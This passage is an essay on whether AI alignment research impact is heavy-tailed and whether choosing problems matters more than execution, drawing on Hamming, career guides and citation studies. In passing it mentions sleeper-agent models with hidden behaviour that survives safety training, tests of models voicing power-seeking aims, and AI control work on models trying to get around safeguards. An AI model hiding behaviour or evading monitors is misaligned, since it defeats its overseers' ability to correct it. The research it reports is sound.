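# Heavy-tailed research impact and the choice of problems in AI alignment

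## What the claim says and where it comes from

AI alignment research studies how to make AI systems pursue what the people who build and use them intend, and how to notice when they do not. Much of it concerns future systems more capable than their overseers. Rohin Shah, who leads alignment and safety work at Google DeepMind, told the careers nonprofit 80,000 Hours in 2026 that he originally worried about how difficult it would be to oversee superhuman models whose arguments people struggle to follow.

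Newcomers to AI alignment are soon told that a few lines of work will matter far more than the rest, so a researcher should worry more about what to work on than about how well the work goes. The advice is older than the field. Its best-known source is a 1986 talk by the mathematician Richard Hamming about science in general. Alignment researchers have since made related claims in career guides, usually using the statistical term "heavy-tailed". Most of the evidence for and against the advice also comes from science at large, because alignment is a young field with few people in it.

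### Terms

A *research direction* is a line of work that someone pursues over several projects. Examples include interpretability, which tries to work out what happens inside a neural network, and scalable oversight, which uses AI models to help people judge and train more capable ones. *Problem choice* covers both choosing a direction and choosing a question within it. *Execution* is how well and how fast a researcher carries out and communicates the chosen work, so it includes writing a clear paper as well as producing working code.

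*Impact* means the difference a piece of research makes to how safely people develop AI. Nobody measures this directly. Studies of science usually count citations instead, but citations measure attention from other researchers, and a paper can get a lot of attention without making any AI system safer.

A distribution is *heavy-tailed* when a small share of cases accounts for a large share of the total. Wealth is distributed this way, but height is not, since the tallest tenth of adults have barely more than a tenth of all the height. A common model for heavy-tailed quantities is the *log-normal distribution*, in which the logarithm of the quantity follows a bell curve. It arises when many independent factors multiply. Suppose five such factors determine the value of a research direction, including whether the problem is real, whether a workable method exists, and whether AI companies adopt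 the result. A direction that is twice as good as the typical one on each factor is 32 times as good overall.

How heavy the tail is depends only on σ, the standard deviation of the natural logarithm. The top fraction *p* of cases holds a share Φ(σ − z) of the total, where Φ is the cumulative standard bell curve and z is the point on the standard bell curve with probability *p* above it. For the top 10%, z is 1.28, so with σ = 1 the share is Φ(−0.28), or about 39%.

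| σ | Share held by the top 10% | Share held by the top 1% | Case at the 99th percentile, compared with the median case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 39% | 9% | about 10 times as large |
| 2 | 76% | 37% | about 105 times as large |

The distributions in both rows are heavy-tailed, but they would justify rather different advice. Half of the total value comes from the top 16% of directions when σ = 1, and from the top 2.3% when σ = 2. How heavy the tail is matters most for a decision, and calling impact heavy-tailed doesn't specify that.

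These shares also describe value *ex post*, once the results are in. They don't measure how well a researcher can predict that value beforehand, or *ex ante*. Lottery winnings, for example, have an extremely heavy tail, but nobody gains by thinking hard about which ticket to buy.

### Hamming's talk

Hamming spent thirty years at Bell Labs, the research laboratory of the telephone company AT&T, where he worked on early computers and invented the error-correcting codes that bear his name. In March 1986 he gave a talk, *You and Your Research*, at Bellcore, the research company of the regional US telephone companies. He wanted to explain why a few scientists do lasting work while many able colleagues do not. The question had bothered him since the Second World War, when he ran computing machines at Los Alamos and, by his own account, envied the physicists he ran them for, such as Richard Feynman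 and Hans Bethe.

In the talk's most repeated story, Hamming started eating lunch with the Bell Labs chemists and asked them what the important problems of their field were. After about a week he asked which important problems they were working on. Some time later he asked why they were at Bell Labs doing their work if it was not important and would not lead to anything important. After that he had to find other people to eat with. In the autumn one of the chemists, Dave McCall, told him that the remark had bothered him and that he had spent the summer thinking about it. McCall went on to head his department and join the National Academy of Engineering. Hamming said he had never heard anyone in science mention the others at the table.

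Hamming's definition of an important problem is narrower than the story suggests. He counted a problem as important only if there was "a reasonable attack" on it. Time travel, teleportation and antigravity would bring any physicist a Nobel Prize and unlimited money, but nobody at Bell Labs worked on them, and Hamming denied that they were important. His rule goes somewhat beyond the advice to work on whatever would matter most if solved, because it makes the choice also depend on the available methods, which change over time.

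This leads to Hamming's second observation, that most great scientists keep between 10 and 20 important problems in mind that they don't yet know how to attack. When a new idea bears on one of them, they drop everything else and pursue it. Hamming treated choosing problems as an ongoing task and set aside time for it every week. From Friday lunch onwards he would discuss only what he called great thoughts, such as how computers would change science and what part they would play in AT&T. During these Fridays he predicted that the ratio of laboratory experiments to computer experiments, then about nine to one, would reverse. "Great Thoughts Time" took up roughly a tenth of his working week, and he spent the rest on the work itself.

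Hamming also discussed those nine tenths at length, and he credited great scientists with tremendous drive. When he complained to his manager, Hendrik Bode, that the statistician John Tukey knew far too much for a man of his age, Bode replied that Hamming would be surprised how much he would know if he had worked as hard as Tukey for as many years. Hamming concluded that knowledge and productivity grow like compound interest, so that if one of two people of similar ability works ten percent more, that person will produce more than twice as much. He offered no data for that figure, and it is hard to see how he could have had any. Taken at face value, though, it makes sustained effort a source of very large differences between scientists, which fits poorly with the view that choice comes first, even though this is the founding text of that view.

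He was just as firm about presentation. He told the audience that scientists have to sell their work through clear writing and good formal and informal talks, and he thought they should spend at least half their time on this. That advice is hard to reconcile with any slogan against polishing.

One of Hamming's own examples could count as either better execution or a better choice of problem. He had to solve a set of differential equations on a digital computer, a routine job, and his method was adequate but ugly. Then he saw that the result would show a digital machine beating analogue machines at the kind of problem they were used for, and that people would study how he had done it. He reworked the method and gave it a proper theory. The numerical answers were the same, but the method carried his name for years, and he considered the work important when it would otherwise have been trivial.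 Hamming described this as changing the problem slightly, though a colleague watching him would have thought he was taking more trouble over the same computation.

In answer to a question, he also said that researchers go stale because they find a technique that works and keep using it after the world has moved on. If he could, he would make everyone change area about every seven years. He meant a shift to something nearby, and he acknowledged that a newcomer does not start with an expert's standing.

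All this evidence is anecdotal, and the anecdotes come overwhelmingly from people who succeeded. Testing whether choosing important problems leads to important work would require counting the scientists who chose such problems and got nowhere, which Hamming did not do. He mentioned friends at Bell Labs who worked as hard as he did and had less to show for it, but he judged the reasons himself, from memory, knowing how their careers had gone. The McCall story, the best-known anecdote about problem choice, is also weaker evidence than its reputation suggests, because McCall told Hamming that the thinking had been worthwhile but that he had not changed his research.

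Hamming saw part of the difficulty. Near the end of the talk he asked whether the struggle to do great work is worth it. He reported that those who had done great work thought so, but admitted that he had never dared to ask the others, and he called this a "biased sample". He raised the problem only for that question, but it applies equally to his views on what makes a scientist great.

What he claimed also differs from what later readers take from him. His central claim was that a scientist who does not work on an important problem is unlikely to do important work. This makes a good problem nearly necessary for important work. It does not establish how unequal problems are in value, or whether someone whose problem is already reasonable would gain more from choosing a better one than from better execution.

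### The alignment versions

Shah's *FAQ* (2021), a page of career advice for alignment researchers that he later revised, distinguishes between the jobs of research lead and research contributor. Leads add value primarily by choosing and leading good projects, while contributors do so primarily by executing projects quickly. Much of what other guides say about this distinction comes from this passage. Charlie Rogers-Smith's *How to pursue a career in technical AI alignment* (2022) reproduces it nearly word for word, with acknowledgement.

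A lead on empirical projects needs strong *research taste*, the ability to judge which questions and next steps are worth pursuing, but only moderate programming skill. A contributor needs strong programming skill but only moderate taste. A lead on theoretical projects needs extremely strong taste, because theory gets so little feedback from reality. In a draft of the guide, Rogers-Smith defined taste slightly more narrowly, as the ability to judge whether a research question is worth pursuing, and referred readers to Shah's FAQ for more. Some organisations' job titles reflect the split between leads and contributors. DeepMind had Research Scientists and Research Engineers, and allowed both to lead projects but expected it only of the scientists. Anthropic gave everyone the same title.

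Shah says the two activities can't be fully separated, so leads still need some skill in execution and contributors need some skill in deciding how to move a project forward. He doesn't rank the roles by value in this passage, so a reader could agree with all of it and still think the field is short of contributors.

The phrase about tails is Rogers-Smith's own. He argues that great work in AI policy, forecasting or some other area is probably better than mediocre technical alignment work "because impact is heavy-tailed". The heavy tail here refers to how good a person is at a job. The argument is a reason to work where one can excel, even if that means leaving technical alignment research, and it has more to do with execution than with picking the right problem.

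Later in the guide, Rogers-Smith turns to directions within an area. He thinks that even within interpretability, or within robustness (the study of how to keep AI systems reliable on unusual or hostile inputs), some directions are "orders of magnitude more valuable than others". If that means a factor of a hundred or more between a top-1% direction and a median one, it corresponds to σ of about 2 in the table above. He gives no data for the claim, but he quotes Shah to similar effect. Shah describes people who enter an area, look at what others are doing, spend minutes or perhaps hours on why anyone would do it, and then stay on that path for years without checking how the work is supposed to lead to a better outcome. He expected this to make much of their work orders of magnitude less useful than it could be. In the quoted passages, this is the closest Shah comes to the strong claim about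 choice, and it is an expectation about other people's work, based on having looked at a lot of it.

Rogers-Smith's practical advice is more moderate than the numbers. He declines to say which type of alignment work is most valuable because the community disagrees widely, and he tells newcomers to choose between theory and experiment by personal fit. He advises students looking for research experience to work on whatever interests their supervisor, without worrying about whether it helps with alignment. Forming one's own views about research directions becomes important, he says, as a researcher gains control over what to work on, but a contributor at a good laboratory may never need detailed ones. He does think most people would agree that anyone *able* to set good, novel research agendas should do so. He calls this a high bar and names Paul Christiano, who founded the Alignment Research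 Center, and Chris Olah, a pioneer of interpretability, as people who have met it.

In *More people getting into AI safety should do a PhD*, Adam Gleave, another alignment researcher, uses Shah's term "research lead" for someone who generates and filters research ideas and decides how to respond to results. Gleave thinks that being one of the few people who can develop a compelling new agenda is among the best roles to fill, but he says leads should also be at least competent at execution.

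Richard Ngo, who has worked at both DeepMind and OpenAI, makes the claim most directly. In *AGI safety career advice* (2023), he writes that most research projects and even most whole research directions will not succeed, since "research is a very heavy-tailed domain". (AGI is artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that matches people across the board.) He therefore advises researchers to look hard for the core intuition behind a direction, the reason to think it will work at all, because mathematics or complicated algorithms can hide the lack of one. He thinks success is even more heavy-tailed in alignment theory, the search for formal frameworks for reasoning about advanced AI. He was not optimistic that any of the theoretical directions on his list would work out, but he included them because the problems are so fundamental that even a partial success could be a big deal.

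Ngo also thinks that asking the right question is often more important than getting concrete results. His example is game theory, where much of the inventing was done once somebody had asked for the optimal strategy in a particular formalisation of a two-player game. He makes a similar argument, with rough numbers, about AI governance, the part of the field concerned with laws, institutions and company practice. A very successful quantitative model might move his confidence in some proposition from 25% to 75%, a factor of three, whereas one plan could be ten or a hundred times as effective as another. He therefore ranks plans first and models last. The numbers are illustrative, and the argument is that the spread between options is much larger than the gain from refining any one of them.

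But the same post opens with personal fit. Ngo writes that the difference between being a great fit for a job and a mediocre one swamps other differences in impact between most pairs of jobs in AGI safety. This need not contradict what he says about directions, since jobs and directions are different things and fit can include taste. It means that he, like Rogers-Smith, believes impact is heavy-tailed both in what people work on and in how well suited they are to it, so calling impact "heavy-tailed" does not by itself show which matters more.

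*AI safety technical research*, a career review by the nonprofit 80,000 Hours, adds practical entry points to the split between leads and contributors, such as admission to a top-10 machine learning PhD for leads and strong software engineering for contributors. 80,000 Hours has separately reviewed the data on how much people differ in productivity.

### The argument in three premises

The full argument does not appear in Hamming's work or in the alignment guides, so the version below is pieced together from both.

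1. The value of research directions is heavy-tailed.
2. Differences in value between directions exceed differences in execution, and a researcher can switch direction without losing the gain.
3. Researchers can partly recognise the better directions in advance.

Therefore an extra hour does more good in choosing what to work on than in polishing the work.

People state premise 1, but the argument needs the other two just as much. Hamming's point about compound interest and Ngo's remark on fit both bear on premise 2, since each describes how researchers working on equally good problems could differ widely in impact. Alignment researchers also disagree about whether their field is short of good ideas or of people to carry them out. The clause about switching matters because people who execute well in one area don't always do so in another. Someone who makes a *pivot*, a move away from the area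 of their earlier work, to a direction five times as valuable has no more impact than before if they are a fifth as effective there.

Premise 3 can hold to different degrees. *Foresight* here means the correlation between a researcher's advance estimates of the value of directions and their true value, both on a logarithmic scale. If foresight is zero, the researcher can do no better than choosing at random, however heavy the tail. If it is one, the researcher ranks every direction correctly before anyone has done the work. Hamming clearly believed in something between the two, since he told his audience that even if great science is a matter of luck, they could still stand on the mountain top where lightning strikes.

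The conclusion goes slightly beyond the premises, because it concerns the *next* hour of effort. Spending that hour on choosing a problem makes sense only if it improves the researcher's foresight, and by more than the same hour would improve the work itself. If a few weeks of thought capture most of what anyone can know beforehand, the right policy is to think for a few weeks and then start the work. Ngo also warns junior researchers against purely conceptual work. He suggests that senior researchers can think well about solutions at a high level because of intuitions they gained from hands-on experience. If he is right, some of the hours a junior researcher spends on execution also help them choose better problems later.

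## Is research impact heavy-tailed?

Premise 1 is about research directions, but most of the relevant data describe other things, such as scientists' careers, published papers or social programmes. All of these show heavy tails, though how heavy varies a lot, and part of the tail often comes from how people measure success.

### What produces a heavy tail

The log-normal model assumes that the factors behind success multiply, but this produces a heavy tail only if the factors also vary widely. Suppose output is the product of two independent abilities, each distributed like IQ scores, with an average of 100 and a standard deviation of 15. The top 1% of people would then produce less than 2% of the total. Nobody has measured the factors behind a research direction, but they plausibly vary far more than these abilities, since a problem can turn out not to exist and a method can fail completely.

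A related mechanism is *O-ring production*, named after the seals whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. If a project has ten steps and every one has to succeed, a team with a 95% chance at each step finishes 60% of the time, while a team with an 80% chance finishes 11% of the time. Differences between teams are much smaller when contributions add up instead of multiplying.

Tails also get heavier when output can scale without limit. A cook can serve only so many people in an evening, but once somebody publishes a training method, any AI company can apply it to any number of models.

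Finally, researchers tend to cite papers that others already cite, even when the next-best paper is nearly as good. A few papers therefore get most of the citations, and the distribution of citations can have a much heavier tail than the distribution of quality.

People often call heavy-tailed distributions "power laws", but that is a stronger claim. In a power law, each doubling of the threshold cuts the number of cases above it by the same factor. In a log-normal distribution, that factor grows as the threshold rises, so extreme outliers are rarer. On a graph with logarithmic axes, a power law is a straight line and a log-normal is a gentle curve, but they can look the same over the range where most of the data lie. They differ among the few largest cases, where there is little data. For example, a log-normal distribution with σ = 2 and a suitably chosen power law both give the top 1% of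 cases 37% of the total, but the top 0.01% hold about 4% in the log-normal and 14% in the power law.

Even large datasets often can't show which heavy-tailed distribution is right. According to an online *Collection of existing material on 'impact being heavy-tailed'*, Brzezinski (2014) found that a pure power law was the single best fit to citations only in physics and astronomy. In other disciplines, the data either ruled it out or fitted several heavy-tailed distributions about equally well. Alignment has only a few dozen directions, which is too few to identify the distribution, so it is more useful to estimate the share of impact held by the top cases.

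### People and papers

Max Daniel, of the grantmaker Coefficient Giving, and Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, informally reviewed research from economics, psychology and the study of science in 80,000 Hours' *How much do people differ in productivity* (2021). In many ordinary jobs, the top 10% produce about a quarter of the output. For heavier-tailed outcomes, such as scientific citations, media sales and startup profits, the top 10% account for between a third and nearly all of the total. At the extreme, about 1% of the founders in a sample from the startup accelerator Y Combinator held 80% of the equity.

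A share of a third is not much larger than a quarter (in log-normal terms, σ is roughly 0.85 versus 0.6), so the mildest of the "heavy-tailed" fields are fairly close to ordinary work. Daniel and Todd think that people often fail to appreciate how much these differences matter, but also that the differences are "often oversold", mainly because records of past output include luck. They guess that expected future output is still heavy-tailed in some important fields, though usually less so than past output.

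Science has a well-known attempt to separate luck from the person. Sinatra, Wang and colleagues, in *Quantifying the evolution of individual scientific impact* (2016), studied 2,887 physicists who had published for at least 20 years, and counted the citations each paper received in its first ten years. A physicist's most-cited paper was equally likely to be the first, the last or any in between. This might suggest that every paper is a ticket in the same lottery, but that model failed, because some physicists' papers did consistently better than others'. Sinatra and colleagues therefore proposed that

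citations = *Q* × *p*,

where *Q* is a factor that belongs to the scientist and stays roughly constant over a career, and *p* is a luck factor drawn afresh for each paper from a distribution that is the same for everyone.

On a logarithmic scale the two factors add, and so do their variances. Sinatra and colleagues estimated a variance of 0.93 for luck and 0.21 for *Q*, so luck accounts for about 82% of the variation between papers. The combined σ is about 1.07, close to the first row of the table in the previous section, and the top 10% of papers would receive about 42% of the citations. *Q* alone has a σ of only 0.46. If luck evened out and all the physicists published equally often, the top 10% of physicists would receive about a fifth of the citations, a lower concentration than for output in an ordinary job.

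Physicists who stayed in the field for 20 years probably differ less from one another than scientists in general do, so this may understate the spread in *Q*. *Success and luck in creative careers* (Janosov, Battiston and Sinatra, 2019) applied the same model to 28 creative fields, including 14 sciences with 1.2 million scientists in total. Luck accounted for just over half of the variance, from 52% in theoretical computer science to 56% in space science and astronomy, which leaves considerably more of it that lasting differences between people could explain.

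We can't tell from the model whether people with a high *Q* choose better problems or do better work on them. Sinatra and colleagues assume that scientists pick projects at random and then improve them by a factor of *Q*. Suppose one physicist reliably picks problems with twice the usual potential but is no better than her colleagues at solving them. Her papers get twice the citations, and her *Q* doubles because it is calculated from an average over her papers. A colleague with ordinary problems and twice the skill would have the same *Q*. Sinatra and colleagues acknowledge that the mathematics stays the same if *Q* reflects other factors, such as the scientist's institution or the size of the research community.

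The model does suggest a rough ceiling on the lasting advantage these physicists had from choosing problems well, though, because *Q* includes that advantage along with skill and everything else that is stable. A physicist at the 99th percentile of *Q* gets about 2.9 times as many citations per paper as the median one, not orders of magnitude more. The ceiling applies only to citations, and it doesn't apply to someone who chooses brilliantly once, since the model counts a single good choice as luck even if it was deliberate.

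*Q* may partly measure fame. In *Stochastic modeling of scientific impact*, Simkin (2021) replied to Sinatra and colleagues with a model that leaves out talent. Simkin and a colleague had earlier traced identical misprints through reference lists and concluded that scientists copy about 80% of their citations from other papers. Purely random copying can make a few papers famous, but it can't explain why the same authors keep having hits. So Simkin made the chance of copying a citation proportional to the logarithm of the cited author's total citations. In this model, authors who were lucky early on attract more citations to everything they write.

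He simulated 1,000 scientists with 25 papers each. In more than half of the runs, at least one scientist wrote three or more of the 25 most-cited papers. If a paper's citations did not depend on its author, the chance of this would be about 0.2%. The simulation also roughly reproduced the distributions of *Q* and *p*.

This shows only that fame could produce the pattern. Simkin concedes that citing is not completely random, since 27% of the winners of the Abel Prize, a leading award in mathematics, are among the most-cited 0.93% of mathematicians. Citations are heavy-tailed even if he is right, but to the extent that he is, they are a poor guide to how much scientists differ in ability or judgement.

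### Solutions to the same problem

A researcher choosing a direction is like a funder choosing among ways to tackle one problem, so data on solutions are probably more relevant than data on people. Todd's *How much do solutions to social problems differ in their effectiveness* (80,000 Hours, 2023) collects all the datasets he could find. The best known covers 107 health programmes in poorer countries and measures the healthy years of life each gains per dollar. The top 2.5% were about 52 times as cost-effective as the median programme.

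However, they were only 11 times as cost-effective as the mean, which Todd argues is usually the fairer comparison. Somebody who picks at random will sometimes choose one of the best programmes, so their expected result is the mean. The same is true of research directions. In the earlier table, a direction at the 99th percentile with σ = 2 is worth 105 times the median, but only about 14 times the mean.

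The table below gives the ratio to the mean for several of Todd's datasets, and the σ of a log-normal distribution that would produce that ratio. The US figures leave out programmes that did harm.

| Dataset | Top 2.5% compared with the mean | Implied σ |
|---|---|---|
| Health, poorer countries | 11 times | 1.4 |
| Climate policies | 8 times | 1.1 |
| US social programmes | 16 times | 1.7 |
| US school education only | 6 times | 0.9 |
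| US criminal justice only | 3 times | 0.5 |
| Education, low- and middle-income countries | 20 times | 2.0 |

In the US data, the spread is smaller in narrower fields, so figures for whole cause areas may overstate the difference between, say, two approaches to interpretability. The last row is only weak evidence against this pattern, because that dataset has just 41 programmes and its "top 2.5%" is a single programme.

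Todd also thinks the raw figures overstate the real differences. Programmes that look best have usually benefited from errors in their favour, and tend to look worse when measured again. The original health data put insecticide-treated bednets at 90 healthy years per $1,000. By 2022, estimates from the charity evaluator GiveWell implied about 6, so the first figure was about 15 times too high as a guide to what a donor could achieve by then. Bednets were still among the best options available. Todd attributes most of the fall to error, and some to donors having already used up the best opportunities.

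Allowing for this, he estimates that the top 2.5% of measurable solutions to a problem are really 3 to 10 times as good as the mean, and he leans towards the lower end. That corresponds to σ between about 0.5 and 1.3, well below the value of about 2 required for Rogers-Smith's claim about alignment directions to hold.

However, Todd's datasets leave out research because trials can't measure its cost-effectiveness. He believes that many of the most effective projects in philanthropy's history were research or advocacy, and guesses that including such work would widen the spread by another factor of 2 to 10. If so, the strong claim about alignment could still be right. This guess is the part of his argument that matters most for alignment, but it rests on his impression of other people's rough estimates.

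Todd's impression, which bears on premise 2, is that plausibly good organisations differ by only about a factor of two in how well they carry out the same programme. He adds that the gap could be much larger for complex programmes in which every step has to go right, and a lot of research fits that description.

### Dividing up the credit

Some critics object to assigning impact to people or actions at all. In her Effective Altruism Forum essay *Critique of the notion that impact follows a power-law distribution*, Sarah Weiler (2024) argues that results depend on everyone who made an action possible, influenced the decision to take it, or acted afterwards. The inventors of the polio vaccine would have saved nobody without the people who distributed it and the public's willingness to take it. Weiler suspects that if the credit were divided among all of them, no individual's impact would be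 orders of magnitude larger than the others'.

Measuring impact by the difference each person makes can count the same value more than once. If two people are both indispensable to a result worth 100, each makes a difference of 100, and the differences add up to twice the value of the result. One remedy is the *Shapley value*, a formula from game theory that averages the difference each person makes over every order in which the group could have assembled. It gives each of them 50. In the discussion under the essay, some readers recommended it, while another thought it needlessly complicated for setting priorities. Someone deciding what to do needs to know how the world would differ under each option, but doesn't need to know who deserves the credit.

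Commenter Jeff Kaufman asked Weiler to compare two people in similar jobs, one giving $100,000 a year and the other $1,000 to the same effective charities. Weiler agreed that the larger donor has 100 times the impact, other things being equal. Within two weeks of publishing the essay, Weiler softened its conclusions and accepted that for some decisions the difference an action makes may well follow a power law. Weiler still thinks counting everyone's supporting work flattens the distribution, and that uncertainty flattens it further when people compare options in advance.

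The objection is weaker for research directions than for individuals, since a direction already includes the work of many people. But it still applies, because an interpretability method makes AI safer only if a company uses it, and its value depends on what other researchers would have developed instead.

### Reinforcement learning from human feedback

None of the datasets above covers alignment directions, so the evidence about them is mostly expert opinion, like Ngo's and Rogers-Smith's, and individual cases. The most instructive case is *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF). People compare or rate a model's answers, and researchers train a second model to predict those judgements. They then train the first model to give answers that the second model scores highly. Paul Christiano worked on the method at OpenAI from 2017 to 2020, as a first step towards supervising more capable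 systems. AI companies later used it in their chat assistants, including ChatGPT. Few ideas from alignment research have been used nearly as widely, so if wide use were the same as impact, RLHF would be far out in the tail.

Christiano defended the work in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (2023). He argued that progress on harder alignment problems is difficult until somebody has built the basic solution, and that more ambitious proposals need the same ingredients. One such proposal is debate, in which AI systems argue opposing sides in front of a human judge. Critics replied that RLHF made AI products more useful and profitable, and so brought dangerous systems closer. Some also argued that it hides bad behaviour without removing the cause.

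The two sides gave very different estimates. Oliver Habryka, commenting on the post, guessed that ChatGPT had done as much for AI capabilities as roughly $10 billion of extra investment, and credited RLHF with most of ChatGPT's success. Christiano thought that ordinary training on good example conversations would have worked about as well. He thought ChatGPT became popular because it was easy to use and because people hadn't realised how good language models had become. His "wild" guess was that his own work at OpenAI had sped up AI progress by a few tenths of a percent over those years and brought powerful AI closer by a few days.

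Part of this dispute is Weiler's problem again. Christiano complained that if every important decision in the industry were credited as generously as Habryka credited RLHF, the effects would add up to far more than the total AI investment. He also thought that others would have developed RLHF before long. If so, developing it early did less harm and also brought less benefit. Christiano said that the most compelling argument against the work having had much impact was that most of the follow-up research didn't work well on GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model. If that research needed stronger models anyway, starting early gained less.

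Both were writing within months of ChatGPT's release, and their disagreement depends on what would have happened otherwise, which can't be observed directly, even in hindsight. The case shows that a research direction can be enormously influential while informed people disagree about whether it helped.

The log-normal model leaves out this possibility, because a log-normal quantity can't be negative. In Todd's data, about 19% of the US social programmes left people worse off. The harm was also heavy-tailed, with the worst 2.5% of the harmful programmes doing about 18 times as much damage per dollar as the average harmful one. In alignment, the danger is greatest for research directions that do both a lot of good and a lot of harm. If a direction does 100 units of good and 90 of harm, its net value is 10, but underestimating the harm by a sixth makes it look like 25. If the harm is really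 110, the direction is worse than doing nothing, and researchers who succeed at it do more damage than those who fail.

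## Does the choice of problem matter more than execution?

Premise 2 is that research directions differ more in value than researchers do in execution, and that a researcher can switch to a more valuable direction without losing the gain. To test it, this section assumes for now that everyone knows how valuable each direction is.

### A model with two factors

Let the value of a piece of research be

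*V* = *D* × *E*,

where *D* is the value of the direction and *E* is the quality of the execution, and let both follow log-normal distributions. Suppose σ is 2 for directions, roughly what Rogers-Smith's "orders of magnitude" requires, and 0.5 for execution. A researcher who moves from the median direction to one at the 90th percentile then multiplies the value of the work by about 13. Moving from median execution to the 90th percentile multiplies it by only 1.9. If σ is 0.5 for directions and 2 for execution, the two multipliers change places and the advice reverses.

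Nobody has measured either figure for alignment, and the evidence from elsewhere doesn't settle which is larger. Todd's range of 0.5 to 1.3 for solutions to social problems may be too low for research directions. The factor of two he sees between good organisations would fit a σ of about 0.5 for execution. But in the O-ring example, one team finishes projects 5.6 times as often as the other. If the weaker team is typical and the stronger one is at the 90th percentile, σ for execution is about 1.3, the top of Todd's range for directions.

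Researchers can also change their choice of problem more easily than their execution. In principle, they can switch problems just by deciding to, while reaching the 90th percentile of execution takes years of practice, and some people never get there. This is probably the best reason to think hard about the choice of problem, even if impact varies about as much with execution. It applies less to researchers who already have a very good problem, since few better ones are left and they may gain more by working faster or writing more clearly.

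The value of a direction and the quality of execution multiply, so good execution adds most on the best directions. If median work on the median direction is worth one unit, executing 50% better adds half a unit there but, with σ at 2, 6.5 units on a direction at the 90th percentile. The more directions differ in value, the more a field loses from sloppy work on an important one, so the usual argument for choosing carefully is also an argument for executing well.

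### Ideas or execution as the bottleneck

Alignment researchers rarely discuss the question in these terms. They ask which is in shorter supply, ideas or execution.

In *How I select alignment research projects* (2024), Ethan Perez describes two ways he picks projects at Anthropic. Working top-down, he starts with a problem and looks for an approach. Working bottom-up, he starts with a promising technique or odd result and works out which problem it helps with as he pursues it. He thinks alignment researchers underrate working bottom-up. He considers many areas "empirically bottlenecked", meaning that people have discussed them for a long time without turning the discussion into an experiment. He has seen junior researchers spend a month reading criticisms of various directions when they could have tried something in an hour.

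One of Perez's projects tested whether language models would say they wanted power or had other undesirable aims. Contractors were writing the test questions, and each round took about a week. Perez got frustrated and spent a weekend having a language model write them instead, which gave him hundreds of tests. He had been giving the project a fifth of his time, but it now looked so much more promising than his main one that he switched. Like Hamming's reworked computation, this is hard to classify as either problem choice or execution, because a better method changed which project was worth doing.

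A commenter objected that Perez was not a good model for choosing projects. The commenter argued that starting from what is quick and easy, and from what other people already talk about, would reliably produce publications but with "basically-zero counterfactual impact", because somebody else would have done something similar anyway. In the model, this is a claim about *D*. The value of a direction to one more researcher depends on how much that person adds to what others would do regardless. On a popular direction, that could be close to nothing, however well the person works.

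Perez replied that people who don't like his research shouldn't follow his advice on selecting projects. He thinks some existing agendas are at least somewhat promising but have too few people working on them, so someone who executes quickly and well could double the amount of good work on one. He agreed that joining an existing agenda is the wrong approach for anyone who finds them unpromising or already crowded. He also likes working backwards from a problem, and did so in his research on "sleeper agents", models with hidden bad behaviour that safety training failed to remove. He guessed that the disagreement was partly about whether ideas or execution are the bottleneck in alignment.

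Perez suggests in the post that when another group seems to be doing the same thing, researchers hold a half-hour call to compare plans, and he says the problems almost always turn out to differ. If so, others would not have done the same work in quite the same form, which would weaken the objection. The commenter could answer that a new angle on a crowded topic isn't worth much. Neither of them checked whether anyone else picked up projects that researchers had dropped, which might have settled the question.

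The right answer may also change over time. Perez recalls that when GPT-3 appeared, few alignment researchers worked on language models, so trying things opportunistically worked well. He expects this to happen again with each clearly more capable generation of models. He favours the top-down approach once people have done the easy work, or when a problem needs solving by a certain date.

In his reply, Perez recommended a 2017 blog post by the machine learning researcher Tim Dettmers, who argues that an idea, its communication and its implementation are equally important to its impact. Dettmers imagines three people. The first has every idea in deep learning but can be understood by only one other person, the second can explain those ideas to the world, and the third can make them work. None of them achieves anything without the others, so he gives them equal credit. If instead one person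 has the ideas and a thousand people can do each of the other two jobs, he gives the person with the ideas a third of the credit and everyone else a three-thousandth each.

The dispute over Weiler's essay showed that credit for past work isn't the same as a reason to do something next. Suppose output is proportional to the product of the numbers of people in three roles, so that all three are equally necessary. Adding one person to a role that already has *n* people then raises output by a fraction 1/*n*. If one person has ideas and each of the other two roles, including implementation, has 1,000 people, a second person with ideas would double output, while another implementer would add 0.1%, a thousandth as much.

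Which role is scarce in alignment depends partly on how good the current approaches are. Gleave generally wants more people to become research leads, but allows that if those approaches are more or less enough, the most valuable work may be implementing and scaling them.

In a December 2025 interview with Robert Wiblin for 80,000 Hours, Shah described a shift in this direction at Google DeepMind. He said his team has plenty of ideas, and the harder part is getting them into Gemini, Google's main AI model. Gemini has to meet perhaps a hundred requirements at once, such as following instructions, running fast and speaking many languages. A change meant to improve safety can unexpectedly interfere with any of the others, so the company can make only a few such changes at a time. Over the previous year or two, the team had increasingly needed people who would "do the obvious thing and land it",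 and fewer who wanted to find the ideal solution and write a paper about it. This means more software engineering relative to machine learning research, although Shah still values research taste, which people need to build good tests of safety measures.

He was talking about one team at one company, and coding agents may have changed which skills are scarce since then. His favourite example of useful outside research also suggests that a company with many engineers and a long list of ideas can still use a better idea from outside. The example was Redwood Research's work on AI control, which looks for ways to use AI models safely even if they are trying to get around the safeguards. DeepMind had always planned to monitor its models, but Redwood supplied a way of thinking about how well the monitoring works, including a distinction between trusted and untrusted models.

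Shah also gave an example in which excellent execution would have backfired. Two or three years earlier, people favoured adding alignment research to models' training data so that models would get better at helping with it. He said opinion had since moved towards filtering such text out, because it could introduce a model to the persona of a malicious AI and teach it about the safeguards it would face. If the newer opinion is right, *D* was negative, and the more thoroughly a company had carried out the plan, the worse the result would have been. Shah concluded that companies shouldn't commit themselves to the current best guess. The same applies to researchers, provided that they are able to switch.

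### What it costs to switch

A change of direction is worthwhile only if the gain in *D* outweighs the loss in *E*. Perez thinks that each project has a fixed overhead of time spent on meetings, reading and getting to know the code, and that this overhead is larger for newcomers. He roughly estimates that a first-time researcher who spends 20 hours a week on a project contributes almost nothing, while one who spends 30 contributes about 10 hours' worth of work. Every switch means repeating much of that overhead.

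The largest study of switching, *The pivot penalty in research* (Hill, Yin, Stein and colleagues, 2025), analysed 25.8 million papers from across science, published from 1970 to 2015. It measured each paper's pivot, meaning how far the paper departed from its authors' earlier work, by comparing the journals cited in each. The top 5% of papers by citations included 7.4% of those with the smallest pivots and only 2.2% of those with the largest. Papers with large pivots were also harder to publish, and the pattern was similar in 1.7 million US patents.

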